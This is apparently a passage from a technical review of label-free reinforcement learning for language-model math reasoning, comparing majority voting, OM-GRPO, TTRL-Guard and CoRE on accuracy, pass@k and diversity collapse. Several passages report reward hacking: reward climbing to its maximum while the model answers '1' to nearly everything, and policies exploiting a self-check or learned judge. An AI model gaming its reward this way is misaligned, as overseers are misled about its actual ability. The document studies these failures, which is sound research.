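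Counting the distinct answers across a whole batch distinguishes ordinary sharpening from giving the same answer to every problem. In training with majority voting, this count fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed. Over the last 50 steps, nearly every answer was 1, although that is the correct answer to only about 2.4% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% over the run, while the training reward rose from 1.35 to almost its maximum of 2.

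OM-GRPO stayed stable over ten epochs on 7,500 problems. That is 75,000 problem visits, compared with about 64,000 in He and colleagues' 1,000-step run, and the peak learning rate was three times as high, so the stability isn't simply the result of a short test. The problems were different, though, and each came up ten times. The learning rate also followed a cosine schedule, which normally shrinks it towards the end, and stability is weaker evidence when updates are small. However, majority voting collapsed under the same schedule.

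Partial versions of the method gave less clear results. When the answer tokens received a quarter of their usual gradient from the vote, training stayed stable. At half the gradient it declined gradually, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. There may be a threshold between a quarter and a half, or a quarter may only slow the same decline.

### When the correct answer disappears

Lin and colleagues compared each problem's accuracy at the first three training checkpoints with its accuracy at the last five. They call a problem degraded if its accuracy started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points, and learned if its accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems degraded under TTRL and 0.7% were learned, while the models solved another 44.5% reliably throughout training.

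That ratio of 31 to 1 comes mostly from one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which accounts for nearly four fifths of the degraded problems on MATH-500. The training settings probably also made the damage worse. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, a mini-batch size of 1 and 32 rollouts per update, all of which hastened collapse in the sweeps by He and colleagues.

Correct answers became rare early in training. On MATH-500, 41.1% of the Llama model's samples were correct while its pseudo-labels were still changing often, compared with 3.3% once the votes had settled. The change took about the first third of training on MATH-500 and a smaller share on the harder AIME problems.

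Lin and colleagues call this damage irreversible, but they observed only that degraded problems rarely recovered. A model with 3.3% accuracy may still be able to produce the correct answers. If every problem kept a 3.3% chance of a correct response, 32 samples would include at least one 66% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because many problems could be at zero even when the average is 3.3%, and Lin and colleagues report only pass@1.

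Their own method, TTRL-Guard, reduced the damage:

| Model and benchmark | Training | Degraded | Learned | Reliably solved throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | TTRL | 53.8% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| | TTRL-Guard | 24.0% | 0.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | TTRL | 12.0% | 1.2% | 24.1% |
| | TTRL-Guard | 5.0% | 2.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | TTRL | 13.8% | 0.6% | 63.0% |
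| | TTRL-Guard | 3.8% | 1.0% | 68.0% |

Some of this protection only delays collapse. When the vote on a problem was once contested but has since settled, TTRL-Guard skips that problem's update with 70% probability, for up to a quarter of the problems at each step. A wrong answer that has won the vote is therefore reinforced less often. Both methods trained for the same number of epochs, so some problems that TTRL-Guard appears to have saved may only have been declining more slowly.

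OM-GRPO also kept more correct answers than majority voting, but not all of them. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks after 30 epochs of training on the test problems. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@k, with k between 4 and 16 depending on the benchmark.

| Model | Before training | Majority voting | OM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.3% / 49.6% | 38.0% / 47.3% | 41.5% / 52.3% |
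| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6% / 46.3% | 33.2% / 37.0% | 34.2% / 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% / 56.8% | 46.9% / 52.2% | 46.8% / 55.2% |

On two of the three models, pass@k ended below its starting value even with OM-GRPO. *Don't Peek at the Answer* describes the result of majority voting on the Llama model as a fall in average response quality, from 36.9% to 35.1%, but that figure combines pass@1, which rose by 5.6 points, with pass@k, which fell by 9.3 points.

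The same researchers tested whether missing answers can come back. They followed 3,795 problems on which none of the first eight rollouts was correct, and OM-GRPO later solved about 65% of them at least once. But this count can only rise, and repeated sampling would raise it even if the model learned nothing. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem has an 85% chance of failing eight times in a row but only a 20% chance of failing 80 times in a row.

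### Whether accuracy holds

Starting from a stronger model reduced the fall in accuracy under majority voting but did not prevent it. Over ten epochs of training with majority voting, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base on held-out MATH problems rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%. With OM-GRPO, which does not reward diversity, accuracy peaked at 80.6% and was still 80.3% at the end of training.

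Lin and colleagues report a TTRL accuracy for the Llama model on MATH-500 that doesn't fit their tracking of individual problems. Degraded problems lost 63 points on average, so their average final accuracy can't be above 37%. Even if every group of problems had its highest possible score, overall final accuracy would be at most about 31%, but the reported pass@1 is 52.1%. Perhaps the reported score comes from an earlier checkpoint. If so, accuracy on this benchmark later fell, and the contrast between rising accuracy and widespread damage comes partly from comparing different points in training.

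Preserving diversity can also lower accuracy when average performance has not yet declined. In Hwang and Hwang's 200-step runs, the bonus reduced pass@1 by nearly 12 points, so a user who wants one response would have preferred the collapsed model.

### Finding the correct answer among the samples

A correct answer that appears once in twenty samples is useful only if there is a way to select it. Majority voting won't select it, because it picks the most common answer. In Hwang and Hwang's runs, pass@32 rose by 15 points, but accuracy with the process reward model rose by only about 4, so most of the extra coverage went unused.

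CoRE, the method of Mehrish and Vascon, tries to find the correct minority during training, and its theory gives a condition for success. Suppose n rollouts share the correct answer, and a larger number m share a wrong one. Without confidence scores, CoRE selects the correct answer only if

similarity within the correct group > (m − 1)/(n − 1) × similarity within the wrong group

With 8 correct rollouts against 24 wrong ones, the reasoning in the correct group would have to be 3.3 times as similar as the reasoning in the wrong group. This is impossible because CoRE compares texts by their weighted word frequencies and rescales the similarity to between 0.5 and 1, so the ratio can't exceed 2.

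When the correct rollouts are outnumbered, they need higher confidence to win. If their average log-probability per token is higher by δ, the coherence ratio they need is multiplied by about e^(−δ/τ), where τ controls how strongly confidence counts. With the gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured, the required ratio for 8 correct rollouts against 24 incorrect ones falls below 1, so the correct group wins even if it is no more coherent.

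However, weighting votes by confidence doesn't reliably help, even across closely related models. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.2% after training on votes weighted by confidence alone, compared with 21.2% after training on plain votes. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 27.6% to 19.2%, though the smaller model's scores are close to what guessing would give.

A selector of this kind also has to be applied early, before correct answers become too rare. CoRE needs at least two rollouts with the correct answer. At the 3.3% frequency that Lin and colleagues measured after the votes had settled, only about 28% of groups of 32 would contain two or more. If a group had two correct rollouts and the other 30 agreed on a wrong answer, the correct ones would need a ratio of 29.

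Selecting correct answers is easier when checking an answer is much simpler than finding one. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded each response according to the model's own check of the arithmetic. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy exploited the checker. Their accuracy then recovered, with more than half of the rewards correct, while the true success rate kept rising.

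Training against a learned judge can fail badly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* used three process reward models as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within roughly 40 steps. The policy doesn't get this opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses when the judge only chooses among finished samples.

### Training with correct labels also loses coverage

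Training with correct labels can also narrow a model's outputs. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 correctly labeled MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, so the later epochs mostly made the model more certain on problems it could already solve.

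Chen and colleagues base their explanation on the small number of rollouts in each group. If one of eight is correct and the true success rate is about one in eight, pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further updates on that problem can't improve coverage, but they continue to concentrate probability, and the effects spread to other problems. Chen and colleagues slightly overstate this by treating every problem with one success as settled, because the success may be lucky. If the model solves a problem only 0.5% of the time, pass@256 is 72%.

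Yue and colleagues (2025) interpreted declines in pass@k as evidence that reinforcement learning does not extend a model's abilities beyond its base model's. Chen and colleagues dispute that interpretation. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the average fell.

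*Don't Peek at the Answer* shows roughly how much voting adds to this loss. After training on MATH, the Llama model's average pass@k fell from 46.3% to 45.5% with labels and to 42.2% with majority voting. On the two smaller Qwen models, both kinds of training raised pass@k, but labels raised it more. These figures understate the harm from voting, because the researchers used the best checkpoint for methods that later collapsed. They also cover at most 16 attempts, whereas the losses in the study by Chen and colleagues were largest at high k.

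Training with labels can avoid part of the loss. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Every rollout in such a group gets a negative reward, which pushes the model away from the errors it just made. A label-free method can't identify these groups directly. RESTRAIN's penalty comes close by treating every rollout as wrong when no answer gets enough votes, but it misses groups in which all the rollouts make the same mistake.
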